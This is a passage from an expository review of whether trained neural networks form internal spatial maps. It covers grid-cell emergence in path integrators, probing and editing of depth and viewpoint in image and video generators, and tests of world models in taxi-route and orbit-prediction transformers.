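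Each unit in the predictive network tended to be active in particular parts of the Minecraft world, which together covered about a tenth of it on average. This size means little, because Gornet and Thomson counted a unit as active whenever its value was in the top 10% of its own range. More interestingly, the active locations clustered together, as they do for place cells, the neurons in an animal's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a certain place.

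### Grid cells and the reports of 2018

Grid cells, which neuroscientists discovered in a neighboring part of the brain in 2005, have a stranger pattern. Each one fires at many places, which form a lattice of equal triangles across the floor. Neuroscientists link these cells to path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements:

new position = old position + velocity × time.

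*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence linking grid cells to path integration. In one experiment, removing a type of receptor disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration.

In 2018, two teams reported grid-like patterns in artificial networks. Cueva and Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to convert a sequence of velocities into position coordinates, and described the appearance of these patterns as surprising. Banino and colleagues at DeepMind, writing in *Nature*, reported grid-like representations in what they called "a generic network trained to path integrate". If the patterns followed from the task alone, evolution and gradient descent would have reached the same solution independently,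 which would help explain why animals have grid cells.

The patterns did not match the brain's very well. Cueva and Wei's grids were mostly square. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that Banino and colleagues' units scored no higher than smoothed random noise on a measure of sixfold rotational symmetry.

Sorscher and colleagues obtained regular hexagonal grids by preventing the network's activations from becoming negative and by changing what it had to output. Like Banino and colleagues, they trained it to produce the activity of simulated place cells instead of coordinates. But they gave each cell a center-surround shape, with strong activity near one spot and a ring of inhibition around it. They had first set out the theory behind this in 2019, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*.

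### Why the target's shape matters

The theory treats the target activity as a sum of waves across the floor. Suppose the central bump has width σ, the inhibitory surround is twice as wide, and the two cancel overall. The strength of the waves with frequency k, where k is 2π divided by the wavelength, is then proportional to

exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²).

This is zero at k = 0, where the two terms cancel, and close to zero when k is large. It peaks at about k = 0.96/σ, or a wavelength of about 6.5σ, so a bump 12 cm wide favors waves about 78 cm long. If the target has no surround, only the first term remains, which is largest at k = 0, so no repeating wave is favored.

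A network that must produce these targets with limited activity does best by representing the strongest waves. Three waves of equal length, running in directions 60 degrees apart, add up to a hexagonal lattice. According to the theory, this is the best combination when activations cannot be negative.

The same calculation, which does not involve velocity, predicts the distance between the places where a grid cell fires. Widening the bump to 15 cm increases the favored wavelength to about 98 cm.

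### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate in a simulated square 2.2 m across, varying the architecture, the training settings and the target. Most learned the task, with a position error below 10 cm. But few developed anything like grid cells, even though a single unit with a high enough score counted as a success and the search concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

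Grids did not form when the training targets were coordinates or plain bumps. Center-surround targets produced grids only in a particular form. Sorscher and colleagues' earlier papers described this target as a difference of two Gaussians with equal heights, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used a difference of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues followed the published description, grids did not appear. In a dense search of the settings that the theory favors, one run out of 1,086 matched the score obtained with the code's formula. Two more runs with the same settings as that run but different random starting weights scored poorly.

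The width of the target determined the grid spacing, as the theory implies. Each network had only one spacing, whereas an animal has several groups of grid cells with different spacings. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells varied widths and several firing places each, as real ones have, the networks tracked their position just as well but had no grid cells.

They argue that researchers who did not already know about grid cells would have been very unlikely to predict them from such networks. This seems right, and it is a serious objection to the claim that path integration alone produces grids. Path integration may still be one of several necessary conditions.

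### The reply

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that hexagonal grids appear "precisely when prior theory predicts they should." They argued that most of the failures came from settings where the theory does not predict grids. In their 2023 paper, they state that center-surround outputs and nonnegative activations are essential.

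The two sides therefore agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests, since neither believes that every network trained to path-integrate will develop grid cells. But the 2023 paper's highlights say that path-integrating networks with nonnegative activations develop hexagonal grid cells, without mentioning the shape of the target. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) object to this omission in particular. They say their complaint was always about presenting a designed target as a minor detail, not about fine-tuning itself.

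Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the theory predicts the results precisely. Networks in the range where it predicts grids often had none, and networks with nonnegative activations developed square lattices as well as hexagonal ones. Sorscher and colleagues had released new code in which plain bumps produced square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these lattices disappeared without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units, although the network tracked its position as well as before. Changing the learning rate or the training algorithm had the same effect.

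Dorrell and Whittington write that plain bumps fit recordings of place cells better than the center-surround target does. They also write that sensitivity to settings would not rule out the theory, because the brain could use the right ones. The theory assumes both that place cells have center-surround responses and that their overall pattern of similarity is the same everywhere in a room. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) examined the second assumption with place-cell recordings from 320 sessions. Schaeffer and colleagues consider both assumptions biologically unlikely.

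### What path integration contributes

Dorrell and Whittington nevertheless conclude that path integration is an important part of the explanation. Models designed only to encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal patterns, but some cells' lattices are rotated by about 30 degrees relative to others'. In the brain, the grid cells in a group have the same lattice, shifted from cell to cell. Adding path integration to the models aligns the lattices.

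Suppose cell B has the same lattice as cell A, shifted a short step to the north. Whenever A is active and the animal takes that step, B should become active, and this rule works everywhere in the room. If B's lattice were rotated, the rule would work in some places and fail in others, so the network would need to learn many separate rules. The shared lattice makes sense mainly as a way to update a position. It is a poor way to encode one, because the activity of every cell in the group repeats at the same spacing and in the same directions, so many different places produce the same activity across the whole group.

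This argument is more convincing than the original claim because it accounts for a specific feature and for what happens without path integration. But it depends on grid cells helping to track position, and the trained networks may not use them that way. Dorrell and Whittington cite two studies in which standard recurrent networks tracked position with cells that respond in parallel bands, and could still do so without their grid cells. A researcher who found the grid cells and assumed that the network was using them to navigate would have been wrong. The grids could be a by-product of the target's shape.

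Other teams have replaced the center-surround target with a constraint that requires steps of equal length in the room to cause equally large changes in the activations. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) builds this constraint into the network. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) imposes it through the training goal and reports that hexagonal patterns appear robustly in a path-integrating network, but a version without path integration needed additional constraints. These results make the grids seem less dependent on one particular formula, although the designers still had to add a constraint beyond the task.

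### Grids without a position target

Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, removed position from the training. Their network receives its speed, how far it has turned, and noisy, incomplete sensory observations, and has to predict the next complete observation. The task is close to Gornet and Thomson's, except that the network also receives information about its movement and the observations are artificial signals that are similar at nearby locations.

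Of the trained network's 2,048 units, 307 were place-like and 58 were grid-like. Its training targets included no place cells or coordinates, so Schaeffer and colleagues' main objection does not apply. Without retraining, the network also reproduced several effects known from animals, such as grid patterns that break up in a maze of parallel corridors.

The number of grid-like units still depended heavily on other choices. The designers made each unit either excite all the units it connects to or inhibit all of them, as most biological neurons do. Dropping this rule cut the number of grid-like units from 58 to 3. Ten networks that differed only in their random numbers had an average of 30 grid-like units (standard deviation 19), compared with 299 place-like units (standard deviation 5). A unit needed a score of 0.3 to count as grid-like, and lowering this threshold to 0.1 raised the count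 from 58 to 542.

According to the paper's abstract, both kinds of unit coexist across 1,000 training configurations. That survey used the lower threshold. Grid patterns did not appear when too much of the input was missing, while place-like units appeared under nearly all settings and are therefore the more robust result.

### Unprogrammed, but dependent on the experimenters

None of these networks was built with a component for storing a map, so all are unprogrammed in the first of the three senses. They differ in how much spatial information they received and in which of the experimenters' choices mattered.

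| Network | Spatial information supplied | What formed | Choices that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind agents | Position, heading and goal | Rough floor plans of new houses | No sight, many training houses |
| Next-picture predictor | None | Position in one familiar world | Access to earlier pictures |
| Path integrators with center-surround targets | Velocity, and place-cell activity as the target | Hexagonal grids | Shape of the target, no negative activations |
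| Sensory predictor | Speed and turns | Place-like and grid-like units | Connection rule, noise, missing input |

The path integrators fail the second test because their training targets were labels for position. They may also fail the third. Although nobody coded hexagons in directly, researchers who knew what they were looking for could try different targets and settings until hexagons appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues believe this often happened. It could happen without dishonesty if teams published the settings that worked and described the rest only briefly.

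A result can depend on the experimenters' choices and still be interesting. The blind agents' maps may depend on blindness, but Wijmans and colleagues chose blindness to rule out other ways of navigating, and it gives the agents no information about a floor plan. The center-surround target, however, already contains the wavelength that the grids later display. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether someone could have calculated the finding from the experimenters' choices without training a network. A short formula comes close for the spacing of the grids, but no such calculation would give the layout of a house that the agent has never entered.

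Robot designers have less reason to care whether a map forms by itself. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes efficient spatial mapping as still difficult for networks to learn implicitly. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) gives a legged robot a memory arranged by location and trains an additional output to reconstruct the maze's layout from it, whereas Wijmans and colleagues deliberately avoided training their network to produce a map.

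## Reading three-dimensional structure out of a trained network, and changing it

The decoder that drew floor plans from the blind agents' memories sometimes added walls that it had learned to expect. Anyone who trains one network to read another faces the same problem, because part of the result may come from the network doing the reading. Researchers who look for depth and camera movement inside image and video models therefore check their readings against controls. Some also change the model's activations to see whether its output changes to match.

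### How a probe works

Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, is a latent diffusion model like Genie 2. It turns a text prompt into a picture by removing noise in steps. Its first version was trained on captioned pictures without depth data. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether the model's activations nevertheless contain the depth of the scene in the picture.

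They froze the network, so that nothing they did afterwards could teach it about depth, and recorded its activations while it generated pictures. One of the recorded layers divides a picture into 16 × 16 cells, with 1,280 activations in each. If h stands for the activations in one cell, a linear probe predicts that cell's depth as

y = Wh + b.

The probe multiplies each activation by its own weight, then adds up the results and a constant b (which Chen and colleagues left out). Training picks the weights that bring y closest to the correct depths in some of the pictures, and testing checks whether the same weights work on other pictures. The team trained on 246 pictures and tested on 371, with a separate probe for each of 16 layers at each of 15 denoising steps.

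An invented scene has no true depths to measure, so the labels came from MiDaS, a network that estimates relative depth from a single picture. At the last step, the probes' root-mean-square error was 0.47 on the scale of those labels. To interpret this error, we need to know how well a probe could do without any help from Stable Diffusion's training.

### When the probe does the work

MiDaS computes depth from ordinary pixels, so a probe as powerful as MiDaS could report depth accurately from any activations that preserve the picture. Its success would not be evidence that the network itself had computed depth. The main reason to use a weighted sum as the probe is that it can do far less computing of its own.

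Researchers also run the same probe on other inputs for comparison. When Chen and colleagues used a copy of Stable Diffusion with random weights, the lowest error was 0.95, about twice the error for the trained network. The error was 0.84 when they probed the part of the program that converts between pictures and the compressed form in which the denoising happens. So the depth reading depends on something the denoising network learned in training.

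In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) compared probes of networks that simulate Atari games with three controls: raw pixels, an untrained network, and shuffled labels, which pair each frame with the answer for a different frame. Zhang scored each probe by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, a linear probe on the IRIS network scored 0.85, while all three controls scored below zero.

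The paddle's position could be read out with a nearly perfect score of 0.9994, but raw pixels gave 0.9989, so this result is almost no evidence of what IRIS learned. The result for the ball came mostly from an early stage of IRIS, which compresses each frame into tokens and already scored 0.83. The transformer that predicts the game added only 0.02.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports a probe's error as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets, which makes results for different networks comparable. This resembles the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, in which a probe has to learn arbitrary answers. If the probe can learn those too, its success on the real question is weak evidence about the network.

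A very simple probe, however, can miss information that is in the network. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, saw no reason why a network should encode depth in a form that a weighted sum can recover, or keep it all in one layer, so they used a larger probe that combines several layers. But a large probe can supply information that the network lacks. Because of both problems, comparing networks with the same probe is usually more informative than any single score.

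### From image models to video models

El Banani and colleagues probed ten image models for depth and for surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face. DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled pictures, did best, and its depth maps included details such as chair legs. Stable Diffusion did almost as well. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, gave blurry depth maps that reflected little more than rough rules such as "floor pixels are close".

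The team then tested whether a model's activations for a point on an object stay similar when the camera moves. They looked for the most similar activations in a second picture, which required no probe. The models matched points well after small changes of viewpoint and very poorly after large ones. They tended to match the right kind of part without accounting for the object's overall pose.

An image model receives one view at a time, but video models are trained on footage that shows the same scene from a moving camera. Huang and colleagues ran frozen video models on clips and passed each model's activations for four frames to a four-layer transformer. This probe had to predict the depth of every pixel, the 3D position of every visible point in the first frame's coordinates, and each camera pose relative to the first.

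The reference answers came from VGGT, a network trained on 3D annotations. LagerNVS also took its starting weights from VGGT. VGGT received all the frames of a clip, while the probe received only four. The clips came from two video collections, CO3Dv2, in which the camera circles single objects, and DL3DV, which shows large, cluttered scenes.

| Network | Point error, objects | Depth error, objects | Pose score, objects | Point error, scenes | Depth error, scenes | Pose score, scenes |
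|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (images) | 0.559 | 0.209 | 0.508 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA (video encoder) | 0.439 | 0.214 | 0.619 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| WAN2.1-14B (video generator) | 0.284 | 0.151 | 0.736 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R (trained on 3D points) | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.769 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

The point errors are multiplied by ten. For the pose score, Huang and colleagues measured the errors in the camera's rotation and direction of travel for each pair of frames, and kept the larger of the two. The score is the share of pairs whose larger error is below a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 30 degrees.

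DINOv2 serves as a control. It processed each frame alone, so the probe had to work out how the frames relate, yet DINOv2 still scored 0.508 for pose on single objects. The probe, a four-layer transformer, can evidently recover a good deal of camera movement from separate descriptions of the frames, and it probably contributes to every other score in the table too. The evidence about the video models is therefore their margin over DINOv2. WAN2.1-14B has a large margin, with about half of DINOv2's point error on objects and little more than a third of it on scenes.

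Huang and colleagues attribute the margin to the exchange of information between frames. V-JEPA's results fit this explanation. Its depth errors were slightly higher than DINOv2's, but it was clearly better at placing points and cameras in a shared coordinate system. But the video models also differ from DINOv2 in their training data and goals, so running WAN2.1-14B on one frame at a time would have been a cleaner control.

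The machine-made reference adds another uncertainty, because the scores measure agreement with VGGT. If VGGT misplaces a glass door, a probe that places it correctly loses points. Shared errors are unlikely to explain DINOv2's low scores, since VGGT is built on DINO features and such errors would favor DINOv2. They matter more for small gaps, such as Fast3R's lead over WAN2.1-14B on single objects. Fast3R and VGGT both learned from 3D annotations and may make similar mistakes, which would raise Fast3R's score. This possible advantage makes WAN2.1-14B's win on the cluttered scenes more convincing.

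The team repeated part of the comparison on those scenes with a probe half as wide. The ranking by point error stayed the same, but WAN2.1-14B's lead over Fast3R shrank from 0.328 to 0.234, while its lead in depth did not shrink. So a little of its apparent advantage in locating points may depend on a capable probe.

Larger models were not always better. Going from 1.3 to 14 billion weights cut WAN's point error by 23% on a smaller test set, but going from 2 to 5 billion raised the error of CogVideoX, another video generator, by 2%. The larger WAN had also trained on additional high-quality data, so its gain may not come from size. Training on 3D tasks also had mixed effects. Aether, a version of CogVideoX trained on these tasks, had a lower point error than the original on cluttered scenes (1.566 against 1.748) but a slightly higher one on single objects (0.501 against 0.485). Its additional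 training data were mostly large synthetic scenes, which probably explains the difference.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the information is useful to another network. They trained VGGT from scratch on the two collections, once with its usual image features and once with frozen activations from WAN2.1-14B instead. On cluttered scenes, the substitution reduced the point error from 2.751 to 1.034. The modified version typically beat the original even when trained on less than a tenth of the data.

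Other researchers have read spatial quantities from video generators with good accuracy. *Gen4U* (2026) reports an average relative error of 7.5% when estimating depth in indoor scenes from a frozen video generator's activations. In *AC3D*, Bahmani, Skorokhodov and colleagues (2024) recovered the camera's path with a linear probe trained on 900 videos and tested on 100. The probe was most accurate in the middle of the network, from about the 13th to the 21st of its 32 blocks of layers.

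Bahmani and colleagues reasoned that the later blocks must rely on information in such a tidy form. They then designed a camera control that feeds the desired camera path into only the first eight blocks, and it produced better pictures than feeding the path into every block. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because the restricted design also added fewer new weights that could interfere with the original network.

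A probe that beats its controls shows that a readout of that size can recover a quantity from the activations for scenes like those in the test, but not that anything in the network depends on that quantity. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four world models used for planning in a simulated pushing task. Linear probes read the state of the task from all four about equally well, with R² between 0.89 and 0.90, but the models' success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

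### A board game as the model test

Researchers can test whether a network's output depends on the information in its activations by changing those activations. Much of this work follows an experiment on Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and others trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its activations with a probe. When they changed the activations until the probe indicated a different board, the network's predicted moves shifted toward moves that were legal on that board.

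Othello suits this test because its rules determine which moves are legal before and after an edit, such as flipping one piece from black to white. Some edited boards could never arise in a real game, so the network could not have memorized how to respond to them.

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) repeated the test with different rules. In one variant, pieces never change color once placed, and every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a piece's square alone determines its color. A probe can still read the colors, but the network does not have to track them. Each simplification of the rules made the edits less effective, although probes could still read the board in every variant.

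### Moving the depth in a picture

Chen and colleagues carried out a similar test on depth. They took the depth map of a generated picture 512 pixels wide and shifted it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. Then they generated the picture again from the same prompt and the same noise. At each of the first three of 15 steps, they paused at every self-attention layer and adjusted its activations until the probe's reading matched the shifted map. The adjustment resembles training, except that it changes the activations h and leaves the weights alone:

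new h = old h − step size × ∂L/∂h,

where L is the difference between the probe's reading and the shifted map. After those three steps, the network finished the picture unaided.

To score the result, the team ran MiDaS on the new picture and compared its depth map with the shifted one. The median error over 1,855 edits was 0.63, compared with 1.02 if the edits had done nothing. The probe's readings are off by about 0.5, so an edit guided by it probably could not have come much closer. In another experiment, the team edited the outline of the main object instead. The overlap between the intended and actual outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.46 to 0.69.

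Scoring the edits by the finished picture is a great strength. The baseline is weak, because Chen and colleagues compared their edits with no edit and not with a random edit of the same size. But this is a minor problem, since there is no reason to expect a random edit to produce the particular map they chose.

A bigger limitation is that shifting a depth map mostly tests where things are in the picture, and much less how far away they are. A network that recorded only which parts of the picture were object and which were background might respond in much the same way. The team also inserted a second object and moved it back in steps. It appeared in the right place and seemed to recede, sometimes becoming blurred as distant things do in photographs. It also shrank, but the team had already shrunk it in the edited map to match the perspective. They present only a few examples of this test,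 because each map had to be edited by hand.

After these edits, the rest of the computation responds to the changed activations roughly as it would if they described the scene's layout. This is good evidence that the network uses information about layout, at least in the early steps. Editing the outline late in the process did not move the object effectively, and other work also suggests that generators determine the layout early. Bahmani and colleagues found that their video generator had largely fixed the camera's movement after the first tenth of denoising.

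*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) likewise focuses on the first five of 50 steps to find the parts of a video generator that determine motion. It starts from activation patching, which replaces one component's activations with those from a corrupted input and measures how much the output changes. Patching can locate the components that matter without a probe, but it does not by itself show what their activations represent.

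### Readings that cannot steer

A linear probe suggests an obvious edit. To change its reading from y to a target y*, one can make the smallest change to the activations that has this effect,

new h = h + W⁺(y* − y),

where W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, converts a change in the reading back into a change in the activations. The new reading will be right by construction. Whether the network's output follows is a separate matter.

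Brodjian and colleagues built a small world called Rayworld, in which two discs drift across a flat floor. An observer at one end sees them as a single row of 128 pixels. A nearer disc covers more pixels and can hide the other, but the network is never given distances and is trained only to predict the next row. The discs' positions could be read from the network's activations, but edits like this one failed to move a disc.

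The team then trained a second function, an inverse map, which takes the discs' positions and produces a complete set of activations for one layer. Overwriting the layer with these activations moved the disc in the network's next prediction. The network could therefore respond to a new position, although changing its activations along the probe's directions had not moved the disc. Brodjian and colleagues think the network works by shifting its recent frames and refining a draft of the next one, and that the inverse map succeeds by approximating this draft. If so, the network predicts the views of a spatial world without forming a single description of where the discs are.

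Their result also suggests that an edit may fail either because the network does not use the quantity or only because the probe points in the wrong direction.

How an edit is scored needs as much scrutiny as the edit itself. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish physically possible from impossible videos using the activations of VideoMAE, a video encoder. The probe was right about 70% of the time. Alam then scaled the probe's weight vector w to length one, added α times the result to the activations of the same layer, and found that the probe now classed every video as impossible. But this addition raises the probe's score by exactly α times the original length of w, whatever the network has learned, so a large enough α will always produce this result.

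Alam also reports that the edit has no effect when made in later layers, and takes this as a sign of where VideoMAE represents physics. But the probe reads layer 5, which the network computes before layer 6, so edits to layer 6 or later cannot change what the probe reads. The experiment shows that changes to earlier layers carry through to layer 5, but not that they change what VideoMAE would predict about a video.

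Zhang avoided this circularity by looking at the Atari networks' actual predictions. The larger the push along the probe's direction, the more IRIS's predictions changed, with a correlation of about 0.97. But a larger push in almost any direction would disturb a network more, so this correlation doesn't show that IRIS uses the ball's position. Showing that would require evidence that the predicted ball moves to the intended place.

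In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied how V-JEPA 2 represents a ball's direction of motion. V-JEPA 2 is a newer version of the encoder that Huang and colleagues probed. Shifting the activations along a single probe's direction left the decoded motion more than 80 degrees from the target, while combining the directions of dozens of probes brought it within half a degree. The direction of motion is spread over many dimensions, so a failed edit along one of them is little evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

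Joseph and colleagues also judged their edits by decoding, though with a separate probe, as Brodjian and colleagues point out. In a different experiment, which provides additional evidence, they suppressed attention between nearby patches and frames in part of the network. This cut the R² for direction from 0.97 to 0.14 but hardly changed accuracy at recognizing objects in still pictures (33.7% against 33.1%). This selectivity makes it unlikely that the suppression simply broke the network.

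A more demanding test is to track an edit's effects over time. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a recurrent network to predict the motion of two colliding discs. They changed its 192 memory numbers once, along only four directions, to give one disc a new velocity. They then let the network run for 12 steps without further intervention and compared its predictions with a simulation that started from the same change.

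The method worked for changing a disc's velocity, meeting the standard Liu and Chen had set in advance: success in at least two of three newly trained networks. Their edits to a disc's position failed the specificity controls, which check that an edit makes the requested change and leaves other things alone. The network's training had also included examples in which a disc's velocity suddenly changed, so it had already been trained on futures like those the velocity edits were meant to produce.

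### Viewing direction, and scenes outside the test

Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, probed and edited a network's representation of a spatial property of a whole scene, the direction from which the camera views it. The scenes contain a red and a blue sphere on a checkered floor. As the camera moves around the spheres, the rendering program adjusts the camera's aim and zoom to keep their centers at the same two pixels. A network can therefore infer the viewing direction only from cues such as the spheres' sizes, shading and shadows, not from their positions in the image.

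Ding trained linear probes on eight frozen image models to estimate the direction. As a control, a small network estimated it using only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows. On new scenes viewed from familiar camera positions, the control was off by 2.4 degrees and the probes by 2.1 to 6.5 degrees. The usual test on held-out scenes therefore could not show whether a probe relied on the model's own representation or on a few measurements of the picture.

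At camera positions well outside the range of the probes' training data, the control's error rose to 63 degrees, where random guessing gives 90. The probes' errors stayed between 6 and 8 degrees for seven of the eight models, but the error was 22 degrees for the eighth, Stable Diffusion 3. These positions were new to the probes but not necessarily to the models, whose training pictures may have included similar views. The result is evidence that the models represent viewing direction in a regular form, and weaker evidence about how they handle views unlike any they have seen.

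CLIP and MAE, a model trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, gave poor depth maps in El Banani and colleagues' tests, but larger versions of both did well here. MAE had the lowest error of any model outside the familiar range. A network can evidently make one spatial quantity easy to read and another hard, so a single ranking of "3D awareness" could be misleading.

Ding then looked more closely at an image generator called PixArt-α. The difference between its activations at the two spheres traces a rough circle as the camera moves around them, and this circle lies in nearly the same two-dimensional plane for every scene. Removing all variation in that plane at the sixth block of layers raised the error of a probe on the seventh block from 7 to 37 degrees, while removing at least as much variation in other dimensions raised it only to 9 degrees. Later blocks therefore get much of their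 information about direction through this plane.

But when Ding edited the plane to rotate the view by 90 and 180 degrees while PixArt-α regenerated the scenes, the view moved by at most 7 degrees. The spheres' material, the shadows and the texture of the floor changed instead. Ding edited only the activations at the spheres, while most of the evidence for a viewpoint is in the floor, the shadows and the background. Chen and colleagues had edited the activations for the whole picture at every self-attention layer, which may be why their edits worked. PixArt-α might still represent the viewpoint in activations that Ding did not edit, and editing those could change the view.

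*Probing into Camera Control of Video Models* (2026) describes a way to move the camera without looking for such a variable. The method uses depth to calculate how far each part of the picture should move for a given camera movement, and builds these displacements into a video generator's denoising. This can be practical, but the geometry comes from outside the network.

Results from either kind of test may not hold for scenes the test did not include, as Ding's results show. Changing the lighting left PixArt-α's plane almost intact. With cylinders in place of spheres, the plane was weaker but similar, and the probe still failed at unfamiliar camera positions. With scanned household objects, no model had a single plane that worked for every scene, and each pair of objects had its own. PixArt-α was among the most accurate models with spheres, but with the scanned objects its errors at unfamiliar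 camera positions exceeded 90 degrees, which is worse than guessing.

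## Where the learned models break down

A general model and a large collection of special-case rules can produce identical output on familiar inputs, so an accurate network may contain either one. Similarly, a driver who has memorized the way from every hotel to the airport gives the same directions as a driver with a map, until a street is closed. Researchers have designed several tests to distinguish a general model from special-case rules, and many networks that score very well on ordinary measures do badly on these tests.

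### Directions without a map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and used a program to fill in the routes. Each training example listed an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as north, north, east. The transformers had to predict the next direction and never received a map of the 4,580 intersections.

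The team made three datasets. The first contained the shortest routes, and the second contained the shortest routes after random changes to the length of each street, to imitate traffic. The third contained routes that wandered at random.

All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal. The network trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. A linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection from each network's activations with at least 91% accuracy.

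However, legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Suppose players of a game drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, would make legal moves in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. Suppose two taxis leave the corner of Pine Street and First Avenue for the same destination. One goes east and then north, the other goes north and then east, and both reach the corner of Oak Street and Second Avenue. From there, the same moves are legal for both. If the network accepts "north, west" after one route but rejects it after the other, it is treating the same corner as two different places.

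They also tested the opposite mistake, treating two corners as one. Suppose a taxi can go north or east from Oak and Second, and also from a corner across town. A network that confuses the two corners will still predict a legal next turn at each. Its mistake appears only a block later, if a left turn is legal north of one corner and illegal north of the other. The test therefore has to check sequences of several turns.

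| Training routes | Training data (tokens) | Same state treated alike | Differences between states recognized | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 1.7 billion | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random | 4.7 billion | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The same-state test is strict. A network accepts a direction if it assigns that direction a probability above 1%, and a pair of routes fails if the network accepts even one continuation after one route but not the other. A probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other would count as an error.

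The test of different states is also unfair to the networks trained on short routes, because passing it requires them to accept every legal continuation, including roundabout ones that never occurred in their training data. The same-state test does not have this flaw, at least for the network trained on true shortest routes, because the shortest way onward from a corner doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. That network's score of 10% on the same-state test is therefore hard to attribute to the test's design.

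To test how the networks handled detours, the team sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with a random legal one and let the network continue from there. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so only about a third of the test routes would have included a detour. Nearly every detour must therefore have ruined the route, whereas a driver with a map would have planned a new one.

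Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-route network's directions. Their method added a false street only when no real street fit the directions, but the map still included streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips alone do not explain the network's false streets.

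But this was the network that handled detours well. Even when three quarters of its turns were replaced at random, 74% of its routes were valid. A network with an incoherent map can evidently navigate well if its training covered enough different situations, so the same-state score alone does not predict how fragile a network will be.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which made them predictable but didn't explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned such a law.

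A transformer with 109 million weights, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted the planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. It also clearly beat simply repeating each planet's last position, which is a useful check because a planet doesn't move far in a week.

The team then used what they call an inductive bias probe. Here "inductive bias" means what a trained network tends to assume when it has few examples of a new task. The test has four steps:

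1. Choose a quantity that depends only on the physical state of an orbit, meaning the masses and the relative positions and velocities.
2. Fine-tune the network, which means continuing its training on the new task, with 100 examples of that quantity.
3. Have the network predict the quantity for other orbits.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of examples, starting from the original network each time.

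If the network organizes orbits by their physical state, it should always make similar predictions for two orbits in nearly the same state. Often its predictions for such orbits differed, and it also often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

In a more direct test, the team fine-tuned the network on 1% of the forces on the planets in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. An orbit reveals almost nothing about a light planet's mass, but that can't explain the poor predictions, because the team had scaled the forces so that mass made no difference. There were also enough examples, since a simple method that looked up the two most similar known states predicted the forces well.

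They next fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law states that

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one group of systems, the program returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. Four other groups produced four other formulas, all of them nonsensical.

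Treating these formulas as laws that the network follows would be a mistake, because a program that searches for a formula will always return one. If the predictions fit no simple rule, small differences between groups can change which strange formula fits best. The better evidence is that the same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had access to the true states.

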